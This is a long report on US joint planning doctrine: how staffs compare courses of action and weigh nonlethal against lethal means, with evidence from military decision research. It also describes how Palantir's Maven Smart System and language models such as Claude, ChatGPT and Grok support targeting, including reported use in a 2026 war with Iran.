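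The strike course wins clearly when speed matters most. Swapping the two commanders' weights for speed and civilians makes the blinding course win, even though the scores stay the same.

A much smaller change reverses the result. With a weight of 3 for speed and 2 for civilians, the strike course beats the blinding course 37 to 35. Moving one point of weight from speed to civilians makes the blinding course win 35 to 34. If speed gets no weight and civilians get 5, the isolation course comes first with 36. The weights are a judgment about what the operation is for, so the commander should set or at least check them.

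The scores are also debatable. The isolation course has a 4 for protecting civilians because cutting the brigade's supply road could also cut off food to nearby villages. A more optimistic officer might give it a 5. With the weights that put civilians first, that would raise its total from 33 to 37, ahead of the blinding course. The totals are less precise than they look because they rest on opinions. Staffs can instead compare courses in words or with plus and minus signs.

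The choice of criteria also matters, because the Joint Chiefs divide military risk into risk to the mission and risk to the force, which leaves out harm to civilians. However, they want courses of action to identify costs "including casualties", and their general definition of risk covers harm to anything "valued". A staff could therefore include civilians without departing from the doctrine. But if nobody makes civilian protection a criterion, it affects the comparison only indirectly, through legal limits or the commander's guidance.

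The table also shows why it matters that courses are distinguishable. If the staff had offered three versions of the strike course, each scoring 2 for the protection of civilians, raising the weight of that criterion would raise every total by the same amount. A commander can express a preference for protecting civilians, or for speed, only if the courses differ in that respect.

### The commander's choice

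The staff then briefs the commander on the results and recommends a course. The commander can accept the recommendation, change it, choose another course, combine several, or reject them all and send the staff back to work. The commander can also put off the decision until after consulting other people.

The power to combine courses can help a commander include nonlethal means. For example, a commander who prefers the strike course could ask the staff to add the jamming aircraft from the blinding course. But if the staff had dropped the blinding course before the briefing, the commander would have had to think of adding the aircraft without help.

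### How firm is the call for several courses?

The 2017 edition has the firmest wording. Among its changes, the Joint Chiefs list a "requirement to provide multiple feasible options at the combatant command level". A combatant command is a large joint headquarters responsible for a region, such as the Middle East, or a function, such as transport. The requirement's stated purpose is to support decisions by the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the Secretary of Defense.

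The requirement therefore covers what a combatant commander gives to superiors in Washington. It does not cover what a staff gives its own commander, and it would not apply to a smaller joint task force planning the river crossing.

It also asks for "options", which differ slightly from courses of action. In the 2020 edition, the Joint Chiefs explain that combatant commanders provide options for using the military together with other instruments of national power, such as diplomacy. Further planning produces courses of action, with costs, risks, timelines, resources and chances of success. If a neighboring country threatens an ally, for instance, the options might be to send ships, station troops in the ally's territory, or help the ally defend itself. Each option could have several courses of action.

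Nonlethal alternatives are easiest to see at this early stage. An appendix to the 2017 edition covers flexible deterrent options, steps planners prepare in advance to discourage an opponent at the start of a crisis. They can be diplomatic, informational, economic or military, and many involve no violence. A government might freeze assets, make a public statement or raise the readiness of its forces. By the time a staff is planning a river crossing under fire, most of these steps have failed or become secondary.

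The requirement for multiple options lost much of its force as a rule in 2019, when joint doctrine became "official advice". In the executive summary of the 2020 edition, the Joint Chiefs write that combatant commanders "provide options", without saying that they must. But habits and training probably matter more to a planning staff than the wording of a preface. The U.S. Army War College's *AY27 Campaign Planning Handbook* (2026), which its editors describe as a primer for planners at combatant commands and the joint forces under them, still treats joint doctrine as authoritative for planning.

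### When time is short

A crisis alone does not excuse a staff from comparing courses of action. In 2017 the Joint Chiefs dropped the separate terms "deliberate" and "crisis action" planning because both use the same processes. Staffs may, however, shorten or adapt steps, or do several at once. The commander can limit how many courses the staff develops and, if time is very short, direct it to develop only one.

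With a single directed course, the staff can still check that the course is adequate, feasible, acceptable and complete, and can wargame it against both enemy courses. But the staff has no other course to distinguish it from or compare it with. They may find that the strike course would work without learning that the blinding course would have worked better.

A commander may still have good reasons to direct a single course of action. One thoroughly prepared plan can be safer than three rough ones, especially when troops have to move within hours. An experienced commander may already have weighed the alternatives mentally, or a higher headquarters may have compared them and chosen one. Doctrine leaves this judgment to the commander. But if the commander has overlooked a nonlethal course, a staff ordered to develop only the strike course has less time and less reason to raise it.

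Faster planning could ease this problem by giving staffs time to develop more courses of action. In the foreword to the 2017 edition, the Joint Chiefs were already looking for tools for "more rapid development, review, and refinement of plans". However, staffs might use the time saved to finish sooner rather than to consider more alternatives.

### Courses of action and engagement options

The call for several courses of action applies to the plan for an operation, while the call to consider nonlethal means applies to each target. The two are easy to confuse because software may offer three "courses of action" for a single strike.

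Suppose the screen shows that a fighter jet, a bomber and a drone could each bomb the relay. These are three engagement options, but none is a course of action for the river crossing, because none explains how troops will cross the river or open the road. All three also use the same mechanism against the same target. A commander who picks the drone has made a decision that may be important for the people near the relay, but has not chosen between ways of carrying out the operation.

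The levels connect as follows:

| Decision | What staffs compare | Who normally chooses | What doctrine expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether and how to use the military in a crisis | Broad options, alongside diplomacy and other instruments | The President or the Secretary of Defense | Combatant commanders provide a range of options |
| How to carry out an operation | Courses of action | The joint force commander | Staffs compare alternatives, unless the commander directs a single course |
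| How to act on one target | Engagement options | A component commander or a delegate | Staffs consider lethal and nonlethal means, with no minimum number of options |

Under doctrine, a staff should give its commander alternative courses of action for an operation, but none has to be mainly nonlethal. When the staff proposes action against a single target, it should consider nonlethal means but does not have to present alternatives. It could therefore follow both publications and still give the commander three courses of action built on bombing, followed by one lethal proposal for each target.

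Doctrine calls for several engagement options or weaponeering solutions for a target. But all of them can be bombs, and the staff does not have to test them as courses of action or wargame them.

When a single strike is the whole mission, the full planning process applies to it. For example, if a government orders a force to silence one radio station that is inciting killings, the staff could treat bombing the transmitter, jamming it and seizing the building as three courses of action and take them through that process.

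If each target had three engagement options, an operation with 200 targets would need 600 options. Wargaming each option against two enemy reactions would take 1,200 games, which no staff could do by hand during a ten-day operation. It therefore makes sense to compare approaches thoroughly once, in the plan, and to make quicker checks at each target. But this depends on the plan keeping nonlethal means available.

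### How the plan limits the choice at the target

Suppose the commander chooses the strike course. The staff turns it into an order that gives units their tasks, sets priorities among targets and assigns forces. The staff does not request jamming aircraft because the course does not need them, so they stay with another command. Nobody asks cyber specialists to look for a way into the relay's control software, or seeks permission to contact the company that runs it.

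On the third day, the land component nominates the relay, and the commander approves it as a target. The air component's staff carefully goes through the four steps of capabilities analysis. It considers jamming, a cyber operation, and asking the company for help. But no suitable jamming aircraft is within range, and nobody has access to the software. The staff also has no permission to contact the company and no time to get that permission, so bombing is the only option left.

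Each of these rejections is correct, and the staff has considered every type of engagement, in line with the targeting doctrine. But the commander had largely settled the outcome by approving the strike course, perhaps without anyone mentioning the relay. An inspector who looked only at the staff's work on the target would find nothing wrong.

The longer a means takes to prepare, the more likely it is to be unavailable later if the plan leaves it out. The request to the company needs no special equipment, so a commander with the right authority could allow it within hours. A jamming aircraft might take days to arrive, and another commander might refuse to release it. Access to the relay's software could take weeks or months to develop, if anyone can get it at all.

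The wording of the plan can have a similar effect. If the air component's order is to "destroy" the brigade's communications, a jammer that silences the relay for two days has not completed the task. If the verb is "disrupt", the staff can consider either jamming the relay or destroying it. Changing the verb later may take only a short message, but somebody has to notice that it rules out an alternative and ask the commander to change it.

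A plan can also preserve alternatives to the main course of action. Planners write branches, which are prepared responses to events that might disrupt the operation. In case they discover that the ambulance service depends on the relay, for example, planners could keep a jamming aircraft on call and get permission in advance to contact the company. However, an aircraft waiting for the river crossing is not available to anyone else.

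The best time to preserve a nonlethal option may be while the staff is still developing courses of action. Targeteers can join at this stage and explain what each course would let them do later. If one of them points out that the strike course leaves bombing as the only way to silence the relay, the commander can add a jammer before approving the plan.

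## Did staffs follow these steps before the software arrived?

Staffs often followed these steps only in part. Officers describe planning staffs that presented the course of action they wanted alongside two weak ones, and targeting staffs that considered jamming or cyber operations only after a bombing plan had run into trouble. Researchers working for the Army also found that experienced commanders rarely compare options when time is short, and that choosing early may not harm a plan. Most of the evidence on planning comes from Army and Marine Corps units, not joint headquarters, but the Army's seven-step "military decision-making process" is similar to the joint one.

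### Token courses of action

Officers call token courses of action "throwaways". *A Lesson from History* (Chersicla, 2023) gives several reasons staffs write them. Some planners want to steer the commander toward the course they prefer. Others think they already know what the commander wants and see no point in working on anything else. Sometimes a staff runs out of time.

In *RPD*, Schmitt, a former Marine officer, recalls a field exercise in the 1980s during which a major on his battalion staff explained how to prepare three courses of action. One was the staff's favorite, another was roughly its opposite and served to show off the favorite's advantages, and the third was so wild that nobody in their right mind would choose it. By custom, the staff presented the favorite second. On that occasion the battalion commander chose the wild course because he thought it would surprise the enemy,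 and the battalion did poorly.

If the major had planned the river crossing around the strike course, the contrasting course might have been one with no bombing. Staffs can therefore present the commander with a mainly nonlethal course that they included only for contrast and that nobody has tried to make work.

The habit seems to have lasted. In *Risk-Decision Methodology*, Brender (2025) draws on experience teaching the Army process and writes that staffs are used to producing one directed course of action "with two throwaways". The officers who give these accounts disapprove of the practice, and none of them estimates how common it is, but Schmitt and Brender describe almost the same pattern about four decades apart.

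### What Army researchers and trainers saw

In *Overview of Army Tactical Planning Performance Research*, written for the Army's own research institute, Fallesen (1993) reviewed two decades of studies, mainly of divisions, and concluded that staffs did not follow the planning procedures closely. They did not always consider several alternatives. When they did, they did not always record the ones they rejected, so they could not fall back on them later. Fallesen blamed both poor training and the procedures themselves, which were imprecise and inflexible and usually took longer than the staff had.

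Over 60 percent of the units in one Army training program for senior headquarters produced unsatisfactory plans. Fallesen links such failures to incomplete planning, too little combat power and poor coordination, so the figure does not measure how many staffs neglected alternatives.

Reports from the National Training Center, where Army brigades practice against a live opposing force, have a similar limitation. In *The 7-Step Model*, Hammel (2004) counted 70 negative trends related to the planning process in the center's reports for half of fiscal year 1998. They ranged from the graphics that units posted to the way commands shared information. Hammel, a former trainer there, infers from the number and variety of these criticisms that units generally followed the process. But the criticisms show only that units attempted it, possibly without seriously comparing courses of action.

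Trainers also cannot watch a staff all the time, so they judge it largely by its products. Hammel points out that a commander who carries out a step mentally may get no credit for it, and that a staff can produce the right product by rote. A completed comparison table is therefore weak evidence that the staff compared the courses of action.

### How experienced commanders decide

The best-known explanation of why commanders skip the comparison comes from a study of firefighters. The psychologist Gary Klein ran it under an Army contract because fire commanders, like military commanders, make life-and-death decisions under time pressure.

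For *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (1988), Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco interviewed 26 fire officers, who averaged 23 years' experience, about 32 unusually challenging incidents, nearly all of them fires. Each officer first told the whole story. The interviewers then went back over it along a timeline and asked about each point where the officer could have acted differently. They looked first for signs that the officer had deliberately weighed options, and asked about other ways of deciding only when they found none. This order makes it less likely that the interviewers prompted the result.

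They analyzed 156 decision points:

| How the officer decided | Decision points | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Recognized a familiar kind of situation and knew what to do | 127 | 81% |
| Consciously compared options | 18 | 12% |
| Worked out a new response to an unfamiliar situation | 11 | 7% |

About 78 percent of the decisions took less than a minute. Even the officers who compared options considered only one or a few factors, such as time or risk, and none did anything like a staff's weighted comparison of courses of action.

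In one incident, an officer led his crew into a burning house and sprayed water on what looked like the source of the fire. The water had less effect than he expected, and the house was becoming very hot and strangely quiet. He ordered everyone out without knowing what was wrong, and within a minute the floor collapsed. The real fire was in the basement. The officer credited a "sixth sense", but Klein and colleagues infer that he had noticed that this fire didn't match the ones he knew.

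From these interviews they built the "recognition-primed decision" model. A commander recognizes the type of situation, and a typical response comes to mind. If it seems good enough, the commander acts on it, and if not, adapts it or comes up with another. The commander therefore considers options one at a time and stops at the first that will work.

The study relied on officers' memories of their decisions, a few of which they had made more than five years earlier. The researchers did not formally check whether different people would classify a decision the same way, and they sometimes had to suggest the alternative that made a moment count as a decision point. They also did not judge whether the decisions were right, so the results describe how experts choose but not how well. Other research supports the description, though. Klein (2008) recalls that groups working separately on other theories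 also concluded that people were not generating and comparing options.

One incident was very different from the rest. A fire at an oil pumping station took about a week to contain, and the local firefighters had never faced anything like it. They made many of their decisions in groups, sometimes over several hours. The table of results shows that they compared options at 8 of 22 decision points, against 10 of 134 in all the other incidents. (The accompanying text gives a higher share, 59 percent, which does not match the table.)

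Attacking a truck-mounted relay that stops for 20 minutes is more like fighting a house fire. Planning a river crossing over ten days is closer to the pumping station, because a staff has time to confer and may face a problem that none of its members has solved before. The firefighter study is therefore stronger evidence about dynamic targeting than about planning a whole operation.

Research on military staffs fills part of this gap. *A Knowledge Elicitation Study of Military Planning* (Thordsen, Galushka et al., 1990) describes how Klein's team used a similar interview method at division, brigade and battalion planning exercises. Fallesen reviewed the wider military research and found that planners who settled on a course early, and examined options one at a time until one was good enough, did at least as well as planners who followed doctrine. Fallesen advised the Army to stop telling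 staffs to avoid early decisions.

These results concern the quality of plans in general and do not show whether an early choice makes a nonlethal option less likely, but the recognition model gives a reason to expect that it does. An officer who has seen hundreds of air strikes and two cyber operations will probably think first of bombing the radio relay. Since bombing would silence the relay, the officer would look no further. An officer who has spent years in electronic warfare might think of jamming first and stop just as early.

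### A planning process built around one course

Klein and Schmitt turned the model into a staff procedure called the Recognitional Planning Model. The commander identifies a promising course of action at the start, with the staff's help if the situation is unfamiliar. The staff then works out the details, looks for flaws, wargames the course and writes the orders. If the course fails, the staff modifies or replaces it, but nobody develops rival courses just to compare them.

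Under this procedure, the staff would not need throwaway courses of action. If the commander favored the blinding course for the river crossing, the staff would work full time on jamming and deception. But a commander who started with the strike course would have no alternative course showing what jamming could do, which is the usual problem with directing a single course.

In 1996 Schmitt wrote the recognition model into the Marine Corps's manual on command and control, under the name "intuitive decision making". The planning procedure attracted some interest at an Army laboratory at Fort Leavenworth, but by his account it never had a chance against the established process.

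### The case for comparing several courses

Hammel accepts that experts decide by recognition but doubts that officers are always experts. The Army regularly promotes people into jobs they have not done, and they may face an unfamiliar enemy. Even a veteran is partly a novice in an unfamiliar situation, and Hammel cites Klein as agreeing that deliberate methods suit such situations better. Hammel would keep teaching junior leaders the seven steps and add the recognition-based procedure for people who know the type of problem well.

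Some of Hammel's evidence is thin. One argument relies on Lieutenant Colonel Hal Moore's success in the Ia Drang Valley in Vietnam and assumes that an earlier version of the Army process guided his decisions. The point about experience does not depend on that example, and it applies especially to nonlethal means. If most commanders know bombs better than cyber operations, they may seriously consider the less familiar option only when they compare courses of action.

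Brender defends comparing courses of action because the rejected ones are useful. A course that could have accomplished the mission can become a branch plan if circumstances change, or a deception plan that the enemy is likely to believe because it would have worked. A throwaway course is of little use for either purpose.

Brender suggests that staffs produce real alternatives by listing the main risks to the mission and thinking of more than one way to counter each. For instance, artillery could suppress the enemy's air defenses, or a deception could divert them. Each answer can lead to a different course of action, and the staff chooses the one that reduces the risks most. But Brender wants staffs to use only risks they can measure, and specifically leaves out public sentiment and the enemy's resolve. A course designed to persuade the brigade to withdraw would therefore get no direct credit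 for weakening its will to fight.

Both sides want the staff to test a plan hard, and Fallesen reports that better planners try to find out how their plans could go wrong. The two sides disagree about whether the staff also needs a fully developed alternative. That need depends largely on how familiar the problem is.

### Why nonlethal means came late

Officers often call bombs and missiles "kinetic" and jamming, cyber operations and broadcasts "nonkinetic". These terms describe the means, while "lethal" and "nonlethal" often describe the effects.

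Salas describes a typical sequence. Intelligence analysts find that an enemy command post must stop working before an operation begins, and targeteers plan to bomb the building. Further analysis shows that the strike could cause too much harm nearby. The planners look for other options, such as an attack on the command post's computer network, only after this finding, when time is short. They may abandon the target or begin preparing an alternative too late to use it.

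Part of the explanation is where the specialists worked. In the air operations centers that Salas describes, most nonkinetic experts worked in the divisions that write and run the daily air plan, and few in the strategy division, which shapes plans earlier. The experts therefore had to fit their capabilities to a concept that others had already written.

The J7, the Joint Staff directorate that trains joint headquarters, reported similar problems in 2018. Its observers judged US forces competent at coordinating kinetic fires but found that they "lag" at coordinating nonkinetic fires with each other and with strikes. Sometimes a joint headquarters formed around one service and kept that service's targeting cycle, which could introduce "a kinetic bias". Commanders used to treat targeting as an add-on to a finished plan, the observers recalled, but by 2018 the observers saw much more targeting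 done alongside planning.

The joint targeting working group is supposed to coordinate the analysis of capabilities before a senior board considers the targets. Joint Staff J7 observers found that the group's meetings too often became rehearsals for the board meeting, which left the different kinds of fires poorly combined.

Scantlin (2020), a civil affairs officer who led the dynamic fires branch at US Indo-Pacific Command, writes that the knowledge of specialists in dealing with civilians gets lost as staff sections compete for attention. Vocabulary also causes friction, because information specialists speak of a "target audience", which can include friendly civilians, while fires officers reserve "target" for the adversary.

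West and Duffy, two Marine Corps doctrine developers, argue in *Combined Lethal/Nonlethal Engagement Methodology* that the doctrine itself has a gap, because the targeting cycle is built around threats and has no proper place for nonlethal work with friendly or neutral people. They propose a single priority list covering threats, friendly people and neutral people. The company that runs the radio relay could then appear on the same list as the relay, which would make the request for the company's help harder to overlook.

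The way targeting data was stored reinforced the preference for munitions. According to Salas, targeting databases were not designed to hold the details that nonkinetic planning requires, and some were separate from one another or classified at different levels. A targeting board could therefore consider every option in a folder and still miss an available one, such as a network attack.

The Joint Staff J7 observers also list getting authority for nonkinetic action among the main challenges, and they tell senior leaders to "fight for delegation" of it. They recommend involving lawyers and information planners early so that the staff knows which approvals it will need. They do not say how long approvals usually took.

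Some cyber and influence activities took a long time to prepare, which added to the delay. The groups planning the different activities could also meet at different intervals, from weekly to monthly.

Nonlethal effects are also harder to predict and measure, which gave commanders reason to be less confident about the results. Salas warns that a badly predicted nonlethal effect could make a situation worse. Choosing a bomb could therefore be a sensible response to uncertainty as well as a habit.

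Exercises did little to build confidence. At large ones such as Red Flag in Nevada, aircraft flew over one range while nonkinetic operations took place on others. Exercise staff told participants on one range about the effects produced on another. Salas argues that this gave people unrealistic expectations of what nonkinetic capabilities could do and how long they took. If commanders choose largely from experience, as Klein's research suggests, artificial experience of nonlethal means is a serious handicap.

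### Complaints without a count

None of these officers, observers or researchers reports how often staffs proposed a nonlethal option or how often commanders chose one. The Army's training figures cover faults in planning, and the firefighter study counts ways of making decisions.

The Joint Staff's observers had the widest view. According to the Joint Staff J7's *Focus Papers* page, they talk regularly with commanders and staffs and compare practices across headquarters. This is a good way to find common problems, but it does not measure how common they are. The individual officers are also arguing for changes, and some have a professional stake in them. For instance, Scantlin, a civil affairs officer, wants his branch to have a bigger role in targeting.

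The number of options that staffs considered would be hard to reconstruct, because doctrine does not require them to record the ones they reject. Without those records from before and after the software arrived, nobody can calculate how many alternatives it removed or added. The share of targets that a force jammed instead of bombing would not be a substitute, because bombing may often have been the better choice. The accounts do show that staffs working without the software did not always produce a wide range of options.

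### Where staffs combined the means well

Staffs could overcome these obstacles. During the Iraq war, the Air Force, Navy and Marine Corps placed electronic warfare officers in the fires and effects cell of the main US-led corps headquarters. Salas credits them with shaping plans early and teaching units how to request jamming properly. They could suggest a jammer while a plan was still being developed, which specialists in the air operations center often could not do.

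US Northern Command, which is responsible for defending North America, changed the order of work by sending new targets to a working group on nonkinetic effects while other staff were still developing the target files. The command's fires staff told the Joint Staff J7 that this allowed time for the long preparation some means require and showed what was possible for "each and every target". In the relay example, cyber specialists would start looking for access before the relay reached the priority list.

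Lethal weapons can also be part of a plan to avoid killing. During the US invasion of Panama in 1989, the joint task force aimed a strike 500 meters away from a Panamanian military base and used leaflets and loudspeakers to urge the soldiers to surrender. The Joint Staff J7 presents this as an alternative to hitting the base and causing casualties, but does not report how the soldiers responded.

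The fullest example is the US-led task force against the Islamic State in Iraq and Syria. In 2015 its intelligence staff asked for detailed analyses of three enemy systems that the commander considered critical. The task force then used strikes, nonkinetic means and ground maneuver against different parts of those systems over time. It put subordinate commanders in charge of many of the operations and gave them access to outside capabilities, including cyber. The specialists who supplied these capabilities helped develop the courses of action.

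The Joint Staff J7 observers credit this approach with the rapid defeat of the Islamic State in key areas, and report that the combination of fires had the greatest effect on its systems. The task force's own staff helped them prepare the account, which does not compare the campaign with one that relied on strikes alone. As in the Sami Ghar operation in Afghanistan, the nonlethal means supplemented the strikes and did not replace them. But the task force's commander had made informing and influencing people a priority, which gave the staff a reason to work on those means from the start.

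## What does targeting software do, step by step?

Targeting software combines intelligence, labels possible targets, ranks the weapons that could strike them and passes on the order. US officials say people still select the targets and approve the strikes. Officials have confirmed that the Maven Smart System helped staffs find targets and choose weapons in the 2026 war with Iran. But most public detail about how it does this comes from demonstrations and Palantir, and none of it covers how the software would compare a bomb with a jammer.

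### Automation in the 2018 doctrine

Staffs used computers for targeting long before Maven. In an appendix to the 2018 edition of *JP 3-60*, the Joint Chiefs of Staff call targeting automation "decision support technology". They urge commanders to automate the steps of the targeting cycle for deliberate and dynamic targets "where possible", while emphasizing careful analysis.

No single tool automated the whole process at the time. Targeteers searched national intelligence databases and linked each target electronically to the objective it served. Models traced how damage to one system would spread to another, such as from a power grid to the fuel production that relies on it. A web service assembled each target's electronic folder from several databases. The Joint Targeting Toolbox covered target analysis, weaponeering and the nomination of targets "for attack". After a strike, programs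 sorted the assessment reports and updated the databases.

Software already paired weapons with targets, too. A targeteer entered the details of a target, and the program used approved data on weapons, delivery and accuracy to find the best pairings. Its purpose was "to minimize forces required to meet the commander's objectives". For the radio relay on the hill, the program might find that one aircraft with one bomb is enough. A jamming aircraft that has to stay overhead for two days looks worse by that measure. The Joint Chiefs say the program can pair a target with a "capability" instead of a weapon, but this works only if a weaponeering program covers that capability.

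The Joint Chiefs also warn against "the temptation to rely on automation for targeting expertise", and consider some tasks poorly suited to automation, especially those that use fast-changing data. Their example is a system that pulls in weather data automatically. The person who receives the data may not know its weaknesses, or whether a forecaster has checked it, and could approve a risky strike because of an expired forecast. The Joint Chiefs therefore want staffs to ask experts whether automated data is suitable. Data about the relay could also go out of date. A database entry listing the brigade as its only user might be correct when an analyst writes it and wrong a week later, after the ambulance service starts using the relay.

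### From Project Maven to the Maven Smart System

The fullest public description of the current system is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an analysis by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington. It draws on public demonstrations, press reports, a book by the journalist Katrina Manson and unpublished Palantir documents.

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to bring AI to military users. Google, an early partner, withdrew the next year after its employees protested, and Palantir took over. "Maven" still refers to the whole program, which includes AI models that recognize objects in images. The Maven Smart System is the platform staffs use to see the results and act on them.

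A main purpose of targeting software is to save analysts from gathering data by hand. They used to consult several disconnected systems, sometimes carrying printouts from one terminal to another. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, told an interviewer that people spent 97 percent of their time collecting data and 3 percent analyzing it. If so, reducing collection time even modestly could greatly increase the time for analysis, including comparing different means of affecting a target. But a headquarters could also use the time saved to process more targets.

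### One target, from detection to assessment

The system's speed matters for targets such as the brigade's truck-mounted relay, which stops for 20 minutes at a time. The steps below follow CSIS's account except where another source is named. The details about the truck are invented.

Maven first combines data on a single map. US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, fed it data from 179 sources in 2024, and the number has since grown. These sources can include drone video, radar, intercepted signals and written reports. In this example, intercepted signals suggest that the brigade's orders pass through a point on a forest road, and a drone is filming the same road.

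Next, a computer-vision model, which recognizes objects in images, finds a truck with a radio mast in the video and draws a yellow box around it. An analyst then confirms or corrects the label, because the models make mistakes. According to Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024 and Military Times cites, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, its accuracy fell below 30 percent. CSIS reports that the system as a whole has improved dramatically since 2024.

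CSIS calls this check "validation", but joint doctrine uses that word for a different check, of law and policy. An analyst who confirms that the yellow box contains a radio truck has not established that the force may attack the truck, or that attacking it would help the river crossing.

Public accounts give the least detail about what happens between confirming a label and approving a target. Palantir's documents list "target management" among the system's six baseline capabilities, but CSIS gives no details beyond the name. (The other five are battlespace management, deliberate planning and execution with AI, computer-vision detections, help sharing intelligence with allies, and generative AI.) According to Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM*, Maven generates targets by cross-referencing military databases with open sources, which may include social media.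 Pentagon policy still requires people to select every target.

A software recommendation can strongly influence a strike even when a human makes the final choice. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Maven recommended the site of a school in Minab, Iran, which a US strike hit in February 2026. The Pentagon has not published its inquiry, so the software's role in the strike remains unsettled. Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir later made dozens of changes to the system. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), also relaying Bloomberg, describes new functions that recheck the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies, such as signs that a building listed as military is now civilian. Maven still cannot correct the authoritative databases by itself, so a person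 has to act on what it flags.

Once the truck is a target, an algorithm can propose and rank nearby "strike assets". The user can compare them by time to strike, distance and fuel. Suppose the truck will probably move in eight minutes and three aircraft are available:

| Aircraft | Distance | Time to strike | Fuel for waiting near the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fighter jet | 75 km | 5 minutes | 10 minutes |
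| Armed drone | 30 km | 6 minutes | 6 hours |
| Attack helicopter | 28 km | 7 minutes | 40 minutes |

The jet would arrive first, the helicopter is nearest, and the drone could wait longest if the truck drove off. Any of the three could top the list, depending on how much weight the software gives each criterion. The public accounts do not include those weights.

All three criteria concern getting a weapon to the truck. They do not cover how long the brigade would lose its radio link or whether a bomb would hurt anyone nearby, so a ranking built only on them would be the same if the truck were parked beside a clinic. The user may be able to judge the danger to civilians separately, because the same interface can show where people live.

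The user then picks an aircraft and orders the strike from the same screen. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* describes personnel planning strikes by clicking, dragging and dropping in one program, which cuts hours or days of work to minutes.

Finally, the user watches the result on the sensor feeds. Video would show a burning truck, but the staff would need intercepted signals to learn whether the brigade had found another way to pass orders. If an aircraft had jammed the relay instead, the video would show an undamaged truck even if the jamming had worked.

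### "Course of action" as a single strike

In March 2026 Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, described going from identifying a target to "coming up with a course of action" and then "actioning that target", all in one system. He said the same work had previously taken eight or nine systems. By September he put the number of systems replaced at "six, eight, ten", according to *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026).

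Stanley uses "course of action" to mean only an engagement option, such as sending the drone to bomb the truck, not a plan for crossing the river.

Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, told CBS in October 2026 that planning 1,000 strikes for a single day used to take 50 people two weeks, and that one person can now do it in four hours. *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI* (Stan, 2026) reports the interview, in which Sankar also denied that AI picks the targets. Four hours works out to about 14 seconds per strike. A planner would probably work on strikes in groups, and other people may have studied the targets beforehand. Even so, nobody could seriously compare lethal and nonlethal means for each target in four hours. That comparison would have to happen earlier, or the software would have to do it.

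Sankar sells the system, and the demonstrations CSIS describes show a user handling one strike rather than 1,000. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, has made a less specific claim. According to Defense One, his planners found that AI can help them do hours or days of work in seconds.

In *Special Report*, Rozouvan's article for the defense publisher Janes, Palantir's representatives say that after a person approves a target, the software can connect the sensor that found it to the weapon that will strike it. In one example, the software sends a message over Link 16, a military data network, to an aircraft's fire control computer, and the pilot only has to confirm the engagement by releasing the missile. In trials, a soldier on the ground approved a target and passed it on by phone or tablet. Polly Scully, who leads Palantir's defense work in the UK, told Janes that the military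 decides how much of targeting to automate, within the law.

These examples concern the underlying Palantir software, which European militaries also use, so US forces may have set up Maven differently. Palantir also told investors that a new software agent, MAGE, helped Maven coordinate drones in a live-fire exercise, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Palantir CEO* (2026). Neither source reports how many kinds of capability the software considered.

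Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that, according to senior US officials, the Pentagon relied on Maven in Iran to identify top-priority targets and to help choose weapons for them. This confirms that staffs used both kinds of recommendation in combat, but not whether they used the ranking shown in the demonstrations or how often they overruled it.

### What large language models add

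Object detection and data fusion do not need large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Maven had both before Palantir connected it to these models through a layer called the Artificial Intelligence Platform.

A language model lets staff question the system in ordinary language. An analyst could ask where the radio truck has stopped this week, and the model could search thousands of detections for a pattern. If the truck returned to the same clearing every second night, the staff would have time to position a jammer. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, told Manson that language models can find such patterns over time. He said they can also help analysts interpret an adversary's intentions and develop possible courses of action.

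Palantir's documents describe several tools built on these models. Maven Threads works with documents that users upload. Maven Agent Studio provides assistants with access to an organization's information and tools, and Maven Logic lets people build new functions without writing code. A separate feature uses a searchable library of the rules to help staff decide which intelligence they may share with allies.

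The most ambitious uses have the least public evidence. In a 2023 Palantir demonstration, an analyst asked an assistant about the battlefield, received proposed courses of action, and used the same interface to carry parts of a plan forward. CSIS notes that the scenario illustrated functions Palantir was still planning. In March 2026 the company published an example in which an assistant received detections from drone sensors and recommended next steps. Neither example shows that a headquarters has used such an assistant to choose an operation's course of action.

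Reports differ on how close Anthropic's Claude, the language model in Maven at the time, came to choosing targets in Iran. Defense One describes it as a sophisticated interface that does not recommend targets directly. According to The New York Times (2026), Claude did not directly create targets but worked with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that listed "target identification" among Claude's uses, along with intelligence assessments and simulated battles.

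The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* credits Claude with suggesting roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. CSIS credits Maven as a whole with about as many first-day strikes, so The Decoder may have attributed the whole system's output to Claude.

The disagreement is partly about words. A model that draws an analyst's attention to a clearing in the forest has not nominated a target, but it may lead someone to nominate one.

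### Which language models Maven uses now

Maven no longer uses Claude. In early 2026, the Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed over contract terms. Anthropic wanted to bar the use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous lethal weapons, while the Pentagon demanded that the models be available for any lawful purpose. The Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, and Anthropic is challenging that designation in court.

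On September 10, Emil Michael, the under secretary of defense for research and engineering, said all the Maven work had moved to other models "months ago". According to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), Maven users had newer versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT, which he said they liked much better than Claude, and they found xAI's Grok much faster than either. *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (Prensa Libre, 2026), an article from the BBC's Spanish service, reports that the Pentagon as a whole had stopped using Anthropic's tools by early October.

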